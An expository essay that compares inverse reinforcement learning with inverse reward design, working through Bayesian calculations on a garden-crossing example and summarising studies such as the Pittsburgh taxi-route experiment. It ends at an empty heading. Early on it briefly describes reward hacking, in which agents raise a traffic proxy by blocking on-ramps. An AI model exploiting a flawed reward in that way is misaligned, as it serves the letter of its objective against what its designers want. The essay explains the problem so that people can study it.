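# Learning a reward from demonstrations and learning it from the reward a designer wrote: inverse reinforcement learning and inverse reward design compared

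## Two kinds of evidence about one reward, in a small example

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and inverse reward design (IRD) are two methods for estimating what a person wants an artificial agent to do. Both grew out of the difficulty of writing reward functions for reinforcement learning. A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to what happens, and the agent looks for behaviour that makes the total as large as possible. People leave things out of these rules, or reward something that only usually goes along with what they want, and the agent then optimises what they wrote. In IRL, somebody performs the task instead of writing a reward function, and an algorithm looks for one that would explain the performance. In IRD, a designer still writes a reward function, but the agent treats it as evidence about what she wants and interprets it in light of the situation she had in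 mind when she wrote it.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) introduced IRD and distinguished it from IRL by what the agent observes. Both agents try to infer the same hidden reward, but an IRL agent observes behaviour, while an IRD agent observes the reward function a designer wrote. A example small enough to work out by hand shows most easily how much this difference matters, but it requires a few definitions first.

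### Environments, rewards and imperfect choices

An environment consists of the states a robot can be in, the actions it can take, and the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state. A grid of paving stones with four directions of movement is an environment. Formally, an environment is a Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step decisions, without the reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call it a world model. A trajectory is one complete run through an environment.

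A reward function gives each trajectory a number. In a linear reward, the simplest useful kind, someone first picks features, which are quantities that can be counted along a trajectory, such as steps taken or cells of grass crossed. The reward is a weighted sum of those counts, so learning the reward means learning the weights. If no choice of weights comes close to what the person wants, for instance because the features leave out something she cares about, neither method can be expected to learn what she wants.

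The true reward expresses what the person wants. Nobody observes it directly, and she may not be able to write it out herself. The proxy reward is the one a designer writes down. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives an example from traffic control. A designer who wants traffic to flow might reward the mean velocity of the cars, and vehicles could then raise the mean by blocking the on-ramps to the highway. Designers usually check a proxy in one setting, the training environment. The agent later acts in a test environment, which may contain things the training environment lacked.

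An agent that does not know the true reward can hold a probability for each candidate. The probabilities it starts with are the prior. When evidence arrives, Bayes' rule tells it to multiply each candidate's prior probability by the probability that the person would have produced this evidence if that candidate were the true reward, and then to rescale everything so that the total is one. The result is the posterior:

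$$P(r \mid \text{evidence}) \propto P(\text{evidence} \mid r)\, P(r)$$

The first factor on the right is the observation model, and all the assumptions about human beings go into it. If people always did what was best by their own lights, the factor would be one or zero and a single slip would rule out the truth. So most of this work uses a softer rule, Boltzmann choice, in which the probability of choosing an option *c* is proportional to the exponential of its value:

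$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{\exp(\beta \cdot \text{value of } c \text{ under } r)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(\beta \cdot \text{value of } c' \text{ under } r)}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over every option the person had. Beta (β) is the rationality parameter. When β is 0, she chooses at random, and as it grows, she gets closer to always choosing the best option. If β is 1 and one of two options is worth 2 more than the other, she is e², or about 7.4, times as likely to choose the better one.

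Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a reason to use this formula rather than another that favours better options. Suppose we know only that a person settles for "good enough", so that on average she falls short of the best available reward by some fixed amount. Of all the ways of choosing that fit this description, Boltzmann choice has the maximum entropy, meaning that it assumes nothing else about her. A larger average shortfall corresponds to a smaller β. This argument supports using the formula when we don't know how people err, but it isn't evidence that they err this way.

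### A choice set and a grounding

Jeon and colleagues also showed that many seemingly unrelated kinds of human feedback fit this one formula, provided one specifies a choice set and a grounding. The choice set is the options the person chose from, and the grounding is a rule that turns each option into robot behaviour. The grounding is needed because a reward function only scores trajectories, and much of what people do to guide robots is not a trajectory. In their example of switching a robot off, the person can press the button or leave the robot alone. The grounding maps leaving it alone to the trajectory the robot was about to complete, and pressing the button to the same trajectory up to that moment, followed by standing still. A reward can score both trajectories, so the press can be treated as a choice between them.

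For a demonstration, the options are the trajectories the person could have performed. The grounding maps each trajectory to itself, so the true reward scores it directly. For a proxy reward, the options are the reward functions the designer could have written. The grounding maps each function to the robot's behaviour when it optimises that function in the training environment, and the true reward scores that behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is likely to write a proxy to the extent that it leads to behaviour with high true reward in the training environment.

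The scheme remains in use. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, apply it to demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, treat every type of feedback as a noisy observation of one hidden reward. They credit Jeon and colleagues with this unifying view but add that it does not by itself provide a method that scales. The sums in the denominators have a huge number of terms when there are many options and many candidate rewards, but only a few in a garden with two paths.

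### The garden

Suppose a robot has to cross a garden. Its owner cares about three features, and her true reward has the form

reward = −(steps) − *g* × (grass cells) − *l* × (lava cells).

The robot's software is given the form of the reward but not its two weights. The grass penalty *g* is either 0 or 2, the lava penalty *l* is either 0 or 6, and all four combinations are equally likely under the prior. β is 1. The training environment has two routes and no lava.

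| Route | Steps | Grass cells | Value if *g* = 0 | Value if *g* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 3 | 2 | −3 | −7 |
| Long | 5 | 0 | −5 | −5 |

Suppose the owner first demonstrates by walking the long route. If *g* were 2, that route would be better than the short one by 2, and under Boltzmann choice she would take it with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.881. If *g* were 0, it would be worse by 2, and she would take it with probability 1/(1 + e²) = 0.119. The priors are equal and cancel, so the posterior probability that *g* = 2 is 0.881/(0.881 + 0.119) = 0.881. The agent's odds that she minds the grass have risen from even to about seven to one.

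This time she stays indoors and writes a reward instead. She can set the grass penalty to 0 or 2, and she writes 2. To learn from this, the agent has to work out what the robot would do under each penalty. With a penalty of 0 the robot takes the short route (−3 against −5), and with a penalty of 2 it takes the long one (−5 against −7). So her choice of penalty was in effect a choice between the same two routes. If her true *g* is 2, the robot's behaviour is worth −5 to her if she writes 2 and −7 if she writes 0. The difference is 2, as before, so the posterior is again 0.881.

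The agreement comes from the setup and is not a general law. It requires that the robot follow its reward exactly. If the owner expects the robot to make Boltzmann-style mistakes with β at 1, as the designers in the model of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect, then writing 2 gets her the long route only 88 per cent of the time. The two proxies then differ less in what they bring her, and the posterior drops to 0.821. The agreement also requires that β be the same for both activities. The demonstrator's β describes how reliably she walks where she would like to walk, while the designer's describes how reliably she foresees what a number will make a machine do, and somebody good at the first may not be good at the second. If the designer's β is halved and the robot is exact again, the agent's posterior after seeing her proxy is only 0.731.

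### Why the menu matters

The second calculation also relied on the agent knowing that 0 and 2 were the only numbers she could have written. With a third option, a penalty of 3, she still writes 2 and the robot still takes the long route, but the posterior falls to 0.815.

With a penalty of 3 the robot also takes the long route (−5 against −9), so two of the owner's three options now lead there. An owner who does not mind grass should write 0. In the original menu she had one way of going wrong, with a probability of 0.119. Now she has two, with a combined probability of 0.213. Because the long route is now more likely to result from a mistake, it is weaker evidence that the owner wanted it. Had she written 3, the agent would have arrived at the same 0.815, because it judges a proxy only by the behaviour it produces, and the behaviour is identical.

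Extra options can also have the opposite effect. A penalty of 0.5 is too small to keep the robot off the grass, so adding it to the original menu gives the owner a second way to get the short route, and passing up both looks more deliberate than passing up one.

| Grass penalties on the menu | Options that lead to the long route | P(*g* = 2) after she writes 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 2 | 1 of 2 | 0.881 |
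| 0, 2, 3 | 2 of 3 | 0.815 |
| 0, 0.5, 2 | 1 of 3 | 0.925 |
| 0 and ten values from 2 upwards | 10 of 11 | 0.632 |

The last row is somewhat alarming. The designer, the garden and the number she writes are all unchanged, but the agent learns rather little from that number because of ten numbers it assumes she might have written.

That may be a quirk of the formula rather than a fact about designers. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, trace Boltzmann choice to Luce's axiom of choice, a principle from mathematical psychology meant for distinct options. They describe a known defect, the duplicates problem, in which adding a copy of an option shifts the probabilities of all the others. To test this, they showed participants a grid with an obstacle in the middle and asked them to pick a path around it. With one good path on each side, 47.5 per cent went left. Other participants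 saw two further paths on the right, much like the first one there. Boltzmann choice predicted that the share going left would fall to 23 per cent, but it was 41 per cent. That estimate is rough, because the group had only 37 people, but it differs significantly from the Boltzmann prediction. It does not differ significantly from the prediction of the paper's own model, which discounts options according to how similar they are to others.

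A simple version of their repair treats options with identical features as one option and divides its probability among the copies. Applying it to proxies instead of paths returns every row of the table to 0.881, but it is less clear whether it should be applied to them. People choosing among drawn paths can see that three of them are nearly the same, whereas a designer looking at the numbers 2 and 3 may not know that they produce the same route, in which case she is not treating them as copies.

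Demonstrations have the same weakness, because the demonstrator also chooses from a set. A second long route, of the same length and also free of grass, would lower the demonstrator's 0.881 to the same 0.815. In practice, the possible routes are easier to identify than the reward functions a person considered, because a map of the garden shows the routes. Jeon and colleagues call a choice set that is hard to identify in this way implicit. They see an advantage in letting the person search a large set that nobody could list for her, but they warn that an agent that guesses the set wrongly may infer a worse reward.

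*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) avoids this problem by having the agent offer the designer a short list of candidate rewards and ask which is best, so the agent knows exactly what the alternatives were. The short list also reduces the computation, because calculating the denominator requires planning the robot's behaviour once for each option.

### What neither kind of evidence reaches

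The probability that the lava penalty *l* is 6 starts at 0.5 and is still 0.5 after the demonstration and after the proxy. Neither training route contains a lava cell, so *l* is multiplied by zero and doesn't affect the value of either route. The person's choice therefore has the same probability under either candidate.

A second demonstration of the long route would raise the probability of *g* = 2 to 0.982, and a hundred would make it almost certain, but the probability of *l* = 6 would stay at 0.5. Larian and colleagues prove that even unlimited feedback in a single environment can leave some ambiguity about the reward, and reducing it often takes another environment rather than more feedback in the first. Suppose the garden's owner is in a second environment, where she can go 3 steps with one cell of lava on the way or 7 steps on dry ground, and she takes the dry route. She would do that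 with probability 0.018 if lava did not bother her and 0.881 if *l* were 6, so this single walk raises the probability of *l* = 6 from 0.5 to 0.980.

With the proxy, the result may seem wrong at first. Suppose her menu had included a lava penalty, and she left it at zero. Surely that suggests she does not mind lava? Under the IRD assumption it suggests nothing, since the robot would have behaved identically in training with the penalty or without it, and its behaviour in training is all the assumption lets her care about. This is the intended result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had in mind a designer who never thought of lava. Her zero records no opinion, and an agent that took it for one would be making exactly the mistake they set out to prevent. (If she did think about lava and put zero on purpose, the agent has thrown away something she knew.)

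The same thing happens in a larger example where more than one weight is uncertain. Jeon and colleagues considered a robot arm that has to balance efficient motion against its distance from a person and from a table. They represented the possible rewards by 1,371 combinations of weights. A proxy that produced the right motion in two training environments ruled out many of them. The rest still produced visibly different motions in two new environments, some of them wrong. It took two more pieces of feedback, an improved trajectory and a comparison, before all the remaining combinations produced the same motions.

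Some gaps of this kind can be closed without a new environment. Mindermann and colleagues describe a flight-booking assistant whose designer adjusts its reward until it picks the flight she wants, a nonstop one for $7. She dislikes overnight flights but never penalises them, because the assistant never wrongly picks one during training, and later it buys one. The training list did include an overnight flight, though it was not the best choice. The assistant could therefore have learned her preference by offering her two deliberately flawed rewards, one that leads to a $6 overnight flight and one that leads to an $8 daytime flight, and seeing which she prefers. The training garden contains no lava, so asking the designer to choose between proxy rewards there would not reveal a preference about it.

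### Acting on an even chance

Now the robot has to cross that second environment, knowing only what it learned in the first. It can take a 3-step path through one lava cell or a 7-step path that avoids lava. Its choice depends on how it uses its uncertainty about the reward.

A robot that takes the proxy literally has no uncertainty. The proxy contains no lava penalty, so the routes score −3 and −7, and the robot crosses the lava. Only the proxy can fail in this way, because it is already a complete reward function and returns a number for any situation, including those its author never considered. A demonstration cannot go straight into a planner, since someone has to infer a reward from it first.

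A robot that does the inference and then maximises expected reward does no better. Its average lava penalty is 3, halfway between 0 and 6, so the lava route scores −6 and the dry route −7, and the robot also crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain that maximising expected reward under a distribution over reward functions is the same as planning with the average reward function, so the agent ignores the uncertainty it computed.

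"Inverse Reward Design" uses risk-averse planning instead. In its simplest form, the robot scores each plan by the least favourable reward it still considers possible, and picks the plan whose worst score is highest. The worst case for the lava route is *l* = 6, which gives a score of −9. The dry route scores −7 whatever the value of *l*, so this robot walks around the lava.

Whether the third robot chose correctly depends on how likely lava is to be harmful. If it is harmful, crossing it leaves the owner 2 worse off than the detour. If it is harmless, the detour adds 4 unnecessary steps. At even odds the second robot's decision is better on average, and that robot would switch to the dry route only if the probability of *l* = 6 rose above two thirds. Worst-case planning makes sense if one suspects that the 0.5 and the 6 are themselves unreliable, which seems a fair suspicion when the designer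 never thought about lava. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that such a robot also avoids unfamiliar good things, like a giant pot of gold.

All of this also holds for the demonstration, which left the agent with the same even chance about lava. The two kinds of evidence can give the same posterior and the same behaviour, but it matters which one an agent has once the agent is wrong about the person.

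### A locked gate

If a gate across the short route had been locked during the demonstration, the long route would have been the owner's only way through the garden, and she would have taken it whether or not she minded the grass. Her walk would then carry no information about *g*, and the right posterior would be 0.5. An agent that did not know about the gate would run the same calculation as before and arrive at 0.881. It could not detect the mistake from the data, since a long walk looks the same whether the gate is locked or open. In an essay on what goes wrong when IRL rests on a mistaken model of the person, Steinhardt and Evans make the general point that if we wrongly think an agent can take some action, we may conclude that it strongly values not taking it.

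Even without a physical gate, a person can miss an option because she doesn't notice it. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one she notices, though a cheaper and fuller packet is on the same shelf. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

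How much harm this mistake does depends on whether the owner minds the grass. If she does, she would have gone the long way anyway, and the mistake only makes the agent more confident of the truth than the evidence justifies. If she doesn't, the agent gives the truth a probability of 0.119 when it should have given it 0.5. Freedman and colleagues simulated both situations in small grid worlds and measured regret, which they defined as the reward lost compared with an agent that knew the person's real options. When the agent assumed the person had options she lacked, the mistake helped very slightly on average if the best option was open to her (a mean regret of −0.04) and hurt if the best option was one she lacked (0.228).

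Mean regret was much higher, at 2.059, when the agent's list also omitted some of the person's real options, and in one run regret exceeded 24. The person's choice could now be the worst item on the agent's list, in which case the agent inferred the opposite of what she wanted. Freedman and colleagues suggest erring on the side of including too many options rather than too few. They drew their choice sets at random, which they call unrealistic, so the direction of these results is more trustworthy than their size.

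The designer chooses among reward functions, and her evidence depends on where the *robot* goes with each one. If the robot can slip under the locked gate, the 0.881 from her proxy stands even if she cannot get under it herself. It would also stand if she could not walk at all. This is an advantage wherever machines can do things that people cannot do, or would do clumsily.

Learning from the penalty the owner wrote can still go wrong. Suppose the gate also stops the robot, and the owner knows this but the agent's map omits it. Penalties of 0 and 2 would then both have sent the robot the long way, so her choice between them is no evidence about the reward, yet the agent still computes 0.881. The inference no longer depends on her body, but the agent must know what she believed about the training environment. It must also know which penalties she considered. If she never considered 3 and the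 agent assumes she did, it computes 0.815 when the correct figure is 0.881.

| | Demonstration (IRL) | Proxy reward (IRD) |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent observes | The route the person takes | The reward function the designer writes |
| What it infers | A probability for each possible true reward | The same |
| What it must know | The environment, and the routes really open to her | The training environment as she pictured it, the rewards she could have written, and what the robot does with each |
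| What it assumes about the person | She tends to take routes that score well under the true reward | She tends to write rewards that make the robot behave well, by the true reward, in the training environment |

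## Inferring a reward from a demonstrated route

The agent in the garden only had to compare four candidate rewards, because somebody had listed them. Usually there is no such list, and an IRL algorithm has to search over every weighting of the features, or even every way of assigning a number to each state. Many of these rewards fit any given walk, and the main IRL methods differ mostly in how they choose among them.

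### Rewards that make the route optimal

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) begins with a demonstrator who makes no mistakes. In the simplest case, the algorithm receives her whole policy, meaning the action she would take in every state, and finds the reward functions that make this policy optimal.

Let *R* be a list of rewards, one for each state. Let *P*ₐ be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under action *a*, and let *P*\* be the same table when she takes her own action everywhere. Each step of delay shrinks a reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. The value of a state to her is the reward there plus the discounted value of wherever her action leads, so *V* = *R* + γ*P*\**V*. Solving for *V* gives (*I* − γ*P*\*)⁻¹*R*, where *I* is the identity matrix. Her policy is optimal exactly when no other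 action leads, on average, to more valuable states than hers does:

$$(P_* - P_a)(I - \gamma P_*)^{-1} R \;\ge\; 0 \quad \text{for every action } a$$

This gives one inequality for each state and action. If every entry of *R* is zero, the left side is zero and all the inequalities hold. They also hold if the reward is 5 in every state. In both cases, no other choice of actions would earn more. Ng and Russell call this problem degeneracy.

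In the garden the inequalities reduce to one comparison. Let *p* be the owner's penalty per step, which was fixed at 1 before, and let *g* still be her penalty per grass cell. The long route (5 steps, no grass) is at least as good as the short one (3 steps, 2 grass cells) when 5*p* ≤ 3*p* + 2*g*, which simplifies to *p* ≤ *g*. Setting both to zero satisfies this. So does *p* = −1 with *g* = 0, which describes an owner who enjoys walking and doesn't care about grass.

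To pick one answer, Ng and Russell prefer a reward that makes the demonstrated policy look much better than the alternatives. Their linear program, set out in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, maximises the sum, over all states, of the gap in value between the demonstrated action and the next best one. It caps the size of the rewards, since multiplying a reward by ten would otherwise make every gap ten times as wide. It also subtracts a penalty proportional to the total size of the rewards, which favours simple rewards that are zero in many states.

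Applying the same method to the garden gives an odd result. The gap between the routes is 2*g* − 2*p*. If both weights must lie between −1 and 1, the gap is widest at *g* = 1 and *p* = −1, which penalizes the owner for grass and rewards her for every step. The size penalty does not correct this, because each unit of either weight adds 2 to the gap. A size penalty below 2 per unit therefore leaves both weights at their limits, and one above 2 sends both to zero. The method does not take into account that people seldom take detours for the sake of the extra steps.

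The assumption of perfect choice causes a second difficulty. Suppose the owner takes the long route on eight days out of ten and the short one on the other two. If she never errs, both routes must be optimal, so *p* must equal *g* and the gap between the routes is zero, even though her taking the long route more often suggests that she prefers it.

### Doing as well as the demonstrator without knowing her reward

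A robot may be able to do as well as the owner without knowing the reward. Over those ten days she averages 4.6 steps and 0.4 grass cells. A robot that also takes the long route eight times in ten has the same averages, so it gets the same average reward, −4.6*p* − 0.4*g*, whatever *p* and *g* are.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this observation into a general method. They call a policy's average discounted feature counts its feature expectations. When the reward is linear in the features, a policy's value is a weighted sum of its feature expectations. If the feature expectations of two policies are within a distance ε of each other, the policies' values therefore differ by at most ε for any weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. This includes the true weights, even if nobody ever learns them.

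Their algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. It finds the weights under which the demonstrator outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds it to the collection. It repeats these steps until the margin falls to ε. A person can then pick an acceptable policy from the collection, or the agent can draw one at random before each run, with probabilities that bring its average feature counts close to the demonstrator's.

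Abbeel and Ng prove that the loop ends and that the number of demonstrations it needs depends on the number of features, not the number of states. On a grid of 16,384 cells described by 64 features, their method came close to the expert's performance with far fewer demonstrations than a program that copied the expert's action in each cell the expert visited in the demonstrations.

They also state that the algorithm need not recover the true reward, as their driving simulation shows. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm learned from each drive. In the "nasty" style, the driver hit as many cars as possible, and the learned weight on collisions was correctly positive. In another style, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored all other traffic. The learned controller also stayed in the middle lane, with weights of 0.81 for that lane, −0.28 for the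 left and −0.51 for the right. But the driver never entered either outer lane, so the demonstration could not have shown that the right lane was nearly twice as bad as the left.

Matching averages also reproduces the demonstrator's mistakes. If the owner's two short walks were lapses, the robot will lapse just as often. When there are more than two routes, many mixtures of routes can give the same averages, so the method also leaves open which mixture to use.

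### Letting the demonstrator make mistakes

Ramachandran and Amir (2007) introduced Bayesian IRL, which drops the assumption that the demonstrator is perfect. In their model, she takes action *a* in a state with probability proportional to exp(β*Q*), where *Q* is the value of taking *a* and then acting optimally. This is Boltzmann choice applied to single steps rather than whole routes. Multiplying these probabilities along the demonstration gives its likelihood under each candidate reward, and Bayes' rule combines that likelihood with a prior to give a posterior over rewards. Because there are too many candidates to sum over, the algorithm samples from the posterior using a random walk that visits each reward in proportion to its posterior probability.

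The method returns a distribution over rewards, and the all-zero reward is no longer plausible. If that reward were correct, the owner would take each of the two routes with probability one half. Ten long walks in a row would then have a probability of about 0.001, compared with 0.28 if *p* is 1, *g* is 2 and β is 1. Once the model allows for mistakes, consistent behaviour is evidence that she cares about something. Rewards that predict exactly the same behaviour keep the same odds relative to each other as in the prior.

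In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) object to modelling a traveller's choices one step at a time. They imagine three equally good paths from A to B. At the first junction, one branch leads straight to path 3, and the other divides again into paths 1 and 2. A traveller who is equally likely to take either branch at each junction takes path 3 half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. On the way back, the junctions come in a different order and the proportions change, though the paths are as good as before. The same defect can make a step-by-step model assign the best route a lower probability than a worse one if the best route passes through many junctions.

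Their alternative assigns probabilities to whole routes. Like Abbeel and Ng, they require the model's average feature counts to match the demonstrator's. Out of all the distributions over routes that satisfy this, they take the one with maximum entropy, the one that assumes least. When actions have predictable results, the answer is

$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)}$$

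Here ζ is a route, *f* with the subscript ζ is the list of its feature counts, θ is the list of weights, and *Z*(θ) is the sum of the numerator over all routes. This is the Boltzmann formula again, with β absorbed into the weights, and it gives the three paths a third each. (In the path experiment by Bobu and colleagues, people did not divide so evenly over near-copies.)

Learning then means finding the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. For one demonstration the log-likelihood is θ·*f* − log *Z*(θ), and averaging over all of them replaces *f* with the observed average, written *f̃*. The derivative of log *Z* is the average feature count that the model predicts, so the gradient is a simple difference:

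$$\nabla L(\theta) = \tilde f - \sum_{\zeta} P(\zeta \mid \theta)\, f_\zeta$$

The weight on a feature goes down if the model predicts more of that feature than the demonstrator's routes contain, and up if it predicts less. At the maximum, the predicted and demonstrated amounts are equal, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee also applies.

With the step penalty *p* fixed at 1 and the grass penalty *g* starting at zero, the model gives the short route a probability of 0.881 and predicts an average of 1.76 grass cells per walk. The owner's ten walks averaged only 0.4. The weight on grass therefore has to fall, so the penalty rises. The fit is exact at *g* = 1.69, where the long route's reward is 1.39 higher than the short route's and its probability is 0.8.

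When actions have predictable results, this likelihood has no lower local maxima where the search could get stuck, but many combinations of penalties may share the highest value. If *p* can vary, every pair of penalties with *g* = *p* + 0.69 fits the ten walks equally well. These pairs include *p* = 1 and *g* = 1.69, an owner who dislikes both walking and grass, and *p* = −0.69 and *g* = 0, an owner who likes walking and is indifferent to grass. If she takes the long route on all ten days, no finite penalty makes that choice certain, so the estimate grows without limit unless something constrains it. Ziebart and colleagues used an optimisation method that favours small weights.

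The number of routes through a real road network grows exponentially with their length, so computing the sum by listing them all is infeasible. Ziebart and colleagues work backwards from the destination, computing for each road segment the total of the exponentiated rewards of all routes from there to the destination. Comparing these totals at a junction gives the probability of each turn. They then work forwards from the start, using those probabilities to compute how often a driver would use each segment on average under the model, which gives the expected feature counts.

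The method needs an approximation when actions have uncertain results. The approximation weights an action by the average of the *exponentiated* rewards that may follow, which gives good outcomes extra weight. Suppose one action brings 0 or 4 with equal chances and another brings a certain 3. The gamble is worth only 2 on average, yet the approximation predicts that the person will take it 58 per cent of the time. Ziebart and colleagues assumed that such randomness has little effect on behaviour, which is reasonable for roads. In a later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, each choice depends only on what has already happened. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) called it the most popular formulation of IRL at the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the original distribution over routes for an approximation in IRD.

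### Twenty-five taxi drivers

Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on GPS traces from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. They split the traces into about 13,000 trips and threw out roughly 30 per cent for being too short, too noisy or too full of loops. They used a fifth of the remaining trips for training and the other 7,403 for testing.

Their map had over 300,000 road segments and 900,000 possible transitions. They described each route by 22 numbers, which gave the miles driven on each type of road, at each speed and with each number of lanes, and the number of turns of each kind. They assumed that the same weights applied to all drivers and all trips, whatever the destination. They limited the model to a fixed class of reasonably good routes, which reduced computation and excluded most routes that went in circles.

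Each model received the start and end of a test trip and had to predict the route. The simplest baseline chose the fastest route based on road speeds. Maximum margin planning, a relative of Ng and Russell's approach, looks for weights that make the demonstrated routes score higher than all others by a margin. The action-based model was the step-by-step model from Bayesian IRL. Ziebart and colleagues scored it twice, once by its most probable route and once by the route with the highest reward under the weights it had learned.

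| Model | Average distance shared with the real route | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability of the real route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-based, most probable route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Maximum entropy IRL came first on every measure, and the paper reports the differences as statistically significant. In shared distance, though, most of the improvement over the fastest route came from learning weights at all. The step-by-step model had already gained 5.4 of the 6.4 percentage points. The advantage is clearer in the last column, where a difference of 1.06 means that the maximum entropy model gave the real routes nearly three times the probability, on a geometric average. (Ziebart and colleagues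 describe these routes as withheld trips in one place and as training trips in another, so it is a little uncertain what this column measures.)

The fitted model also predicted where a driver was heading. Given part of a trip, Bayes' rule raises the probability of destinations for which the route so far would be sensible. A cab going steadily west, for example, is probably not heading for the east side.

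All of these scores measure how well the model predicts routes. Nobody knew the drivers' true reward, so the learned weights could not be compared with it. A driver may avoid left turns because they are slow or because they are dangerous, and the model predicts the same route in either case. Some reasons also lay outside the 22 features, which did not include weather or time. Ziebart and colleagues mention drivers who avoid a steep road only in winter or a particular road only at rush hour. The model can only attribute such detours to lanes, speeds and turns, or to chance.

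### Different rewards, the same behaviour

Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that inferring the wrong reward matters a great deal if the goal is to learn what the demonstrator wants, but does no harm if the goal is only to imitate her. They work out which rewards remain possible given the demonstrator's complete policy, for demonstrators who are optimal, who follow Boltzmann choice, or who maximise causal entropy. In all three cases more than one reward remains, even if the model of the demonstrator is correct.

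Scaling is the easiest change to see. Doubling every reward doesn't change which route is best. It makes a Boltzmann demonstrator take that route more consistently, but halving β cancels this effect, so behaviour can reveal only the product of β and the reward. An owner who minds grass a lot but chooses routes carelessly walks just like one who minds it half as much and chooses twice as carefully.

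Another change, potential shaping, can make individual rewards nearly unrecognisable. Give every state *s* an arbitrary number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and add to the reward for moving from *s* to *s′* the quantity

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Whatever the agent gains by entering a state of high potential, it loses on leaving. With *p* = 1, *g* = 2 and no discounting, the three moves of the short route through the garden are worth −3, −3 and −1, or −7 in total. If the first grass cell has a potential of 10 and every other cell has a potential of zero, the moves become worth +7, −13 and −1, and the total is still −7. The long route does not touch that cell, so its total stays at −5. The owner would make the same choices under both rewards, but anyone reading the new one would think that she loves reaching the first grass cell and hates leaving it.

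The last change moves reward between the possible results of an action. Suppose the owner can cross a pond by a bridge, for a reward of −2 because of the extra walking, or on stepping stones, which keep her dry nine times in ten. On the stones, her reward is 0 if she stays dry and −10 if she gets wet, so it averages −1 and she prefers them to the bridge. Now suppose the stones instead give −2 for crossing dry and +8 for falling in. The average is 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × 8, which is also −1. As long as a wet crossing has no other consequences, she would behave identically, even though she is now rewarded for falling into the pond. Skalse and Abate note that this kind of ambiguity was missing from earlier analyses because the reward in them could not depend on the state in which an action ends.

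These changes differ in how much harm they do when the agent moves to a new environment. Scaling does none if the agent picks the best plan, and potential shaping does none if the discount factor stays the same, because the added rewards cancel along any path. Redistribution between results relies on the exact probabilities in the training environment. If rain makes the stones so slippery that the owner would fall in on half her crossings, she loses 5 on average by crossing them, so she takes the bridge. A robot with the redistributed reward, which explained every dry-weather crossing perfectly, computes 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 8 = +3 and heads for the stones.

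A linear reward with few features rules out most of these disguises, since no weighting of steps and grass cells can express a preference for one particular patch of lawn. Some ambiguity remains, as the ridge in the garden showed. The two owners on it, one who dislikes walking and one who likes it, both take the long route eight times in ten. But a robot choosing between two grass-free paths home, of 2 and 4 steps, will take the short one if it has learned the first owner's reward and the long one if it has learned the second's. Watching the owners choose between those paths would also have distinguished their rewards. In 2021, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved more generally that if demonstrators maximise entropy along with reward, their actions in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, determine the reward up to a constant.

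### Good imitation from a useless reward

The learned rewards discussed so far reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour at least in the original environment, but rewards learned with many current methods may not. Early IRL algorithms found the best policy afresh each time they adjusted the reward, which is too slow when the policy is a large neural network. Adversarial methods instead train the reward and the agent together. One network learns to distinguish the expert's moves from the agent's, and the agent earns reward for moves that this network classifies as the expert's.

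Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024), in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, checked what remains of such a reward after training. They gave a simulated robot arm a task, such as reaching past a wall, and a rule of good conduct to follow while doing it. In one version, a point on the arm had to move at a set speed. The algorithm was given the reward for the task and had to learn the rule from 60,000 expert trajectories. Because the researchers had written the rule themselves, they could compare it with what the algorithm learned, which was impossible with the taxi drivers.

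The agent trained alongside the reward learned the right speed. The researchers then used the final reward to train a new agent from scratch on the same task with the same target. The new agent completed the task but did not keep to the speed. A likely reason is that by the end of training the reward only has to separate the expert from an agent that already behaves much like it, and never has to guide an untrained agent from start to finish. The taxi model does not have this problem, because its weights come from solving the whole prediction problem at every step, so solving it again with the final weights gives the same routes.

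When Glazer and colleagues learned the speed rule within one type of task, new agents reached 82 to 93 per cent of the required speed on that type, but only 20 to 50 per cent on other types. They report that training on many types of task at once produced a reward that did carry over to other types. A single reward then has to account for the expert's behaviour in all of them, and the quirks of any one task become less useful for telling the expert from the agent. The two rules they tested were very simple, so it is unclear how well this would work for something like handling delicate objects with care.

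### Choosing which demonstration to ask for

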